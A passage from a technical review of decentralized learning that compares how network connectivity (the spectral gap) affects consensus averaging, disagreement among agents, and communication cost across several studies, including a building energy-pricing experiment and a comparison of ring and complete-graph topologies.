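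The researchers used one averaging round per step and argue that the spectral gap was large enough for one round to suffice, but each building moved only 1% of the way towards its neighbours' average per round. With seven agents, that keeps λ at 0.988 or higher on any network, even a complete graph. The factor λ/(1−λ) is then at least 85, and with α = 0.01 the bound is at least 0.85G. Although the network mixed slowly, the prices agreed well in the experiment because the run was long and the differences stayed manageable.

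The main comparison used a single network of two weakly connected groups. Turning averaging off changes λ to 1, so the study compares results with and without communication, but doesn't show how much a better-connected network would help. In a separate test with 10 to 1,000 agents, the prices still converged to a common value, and computing time grew linearly with the number of agents.

### What the experiments measured

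The studies measured different outcomes, which makes their results hard to compare directly.

| Study | Did λ vary? | Disagreement | Learning result | Cost of communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duchi and colleagues | Yes, through network type and size | Not reported separately | Cost of the worst agent | Rounds only |
| Neglia and colleagues | Yes, from ring to complete graph | Not reported separately | Loss of the averaged model | Time, with instant messages |
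| Vogels and colleagues | Yes, across many networks | Similarity of agents' models | Training loss and test accuracy | Steps only |
| Varela and colleagues | No | Not reported | Best average return | Not compared |
| Amaya-Corredor and colleagues | Only by turning averaging off, or with team size | Spread of the prices | Energy cost and unmet demand | Computing time |

The choice of performance measure can hide the effect of a network. Neglia and colleagues evaluated a model averaged over all agents and iterations. If the agents disagree, no agent has that model, and some may have much worse ones. Duchi and colleagues reported the worst agent's performance, so their results include the effect of disagreement. That measure is often more relevant when agents must act on their own parameters.

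None of the studies in the table compares networks by learning per message, but their results allow rough estimates. In a round of averaging, 16 agents send 32 messages on a ring and 240 on a complete graph. If both reach the same loss in the same number of rounds, the complete graph uses 7.5 times as many messages. The star and ring of 32 agents have 31 and 32 links, so they send almost the same number of messages per round, and the ring's lower loss means it also learns more per message.

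These counts overstate how much communication exact averaging needs in a data centre. Machines can compute the exact average by passing partial sums around a ring, a procedure called ring all-reduce. Each of 16 machines then sends slightly less than two copies of the model in total, about as much data as sending its model to two neighbours. However, the procedure takes 30 consecutive steps, and a single slow machine delays all the others. The main advantage of sparse averaging in a data centre is therefore shorter waiting.

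For cooperative reinforcement learning, there is little direct evidence on the effect of λ. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues varied neighbourhood size, and Jiang and colleagues compared three networks of five agents. Both found only small differences in final performance. An experiment could settle the question by training a larger team whose agents have different private rewards on networks with widely different spectral gaps, tuning the step size for each network, and reporting disagreement, every agent's return, and the number of messages.
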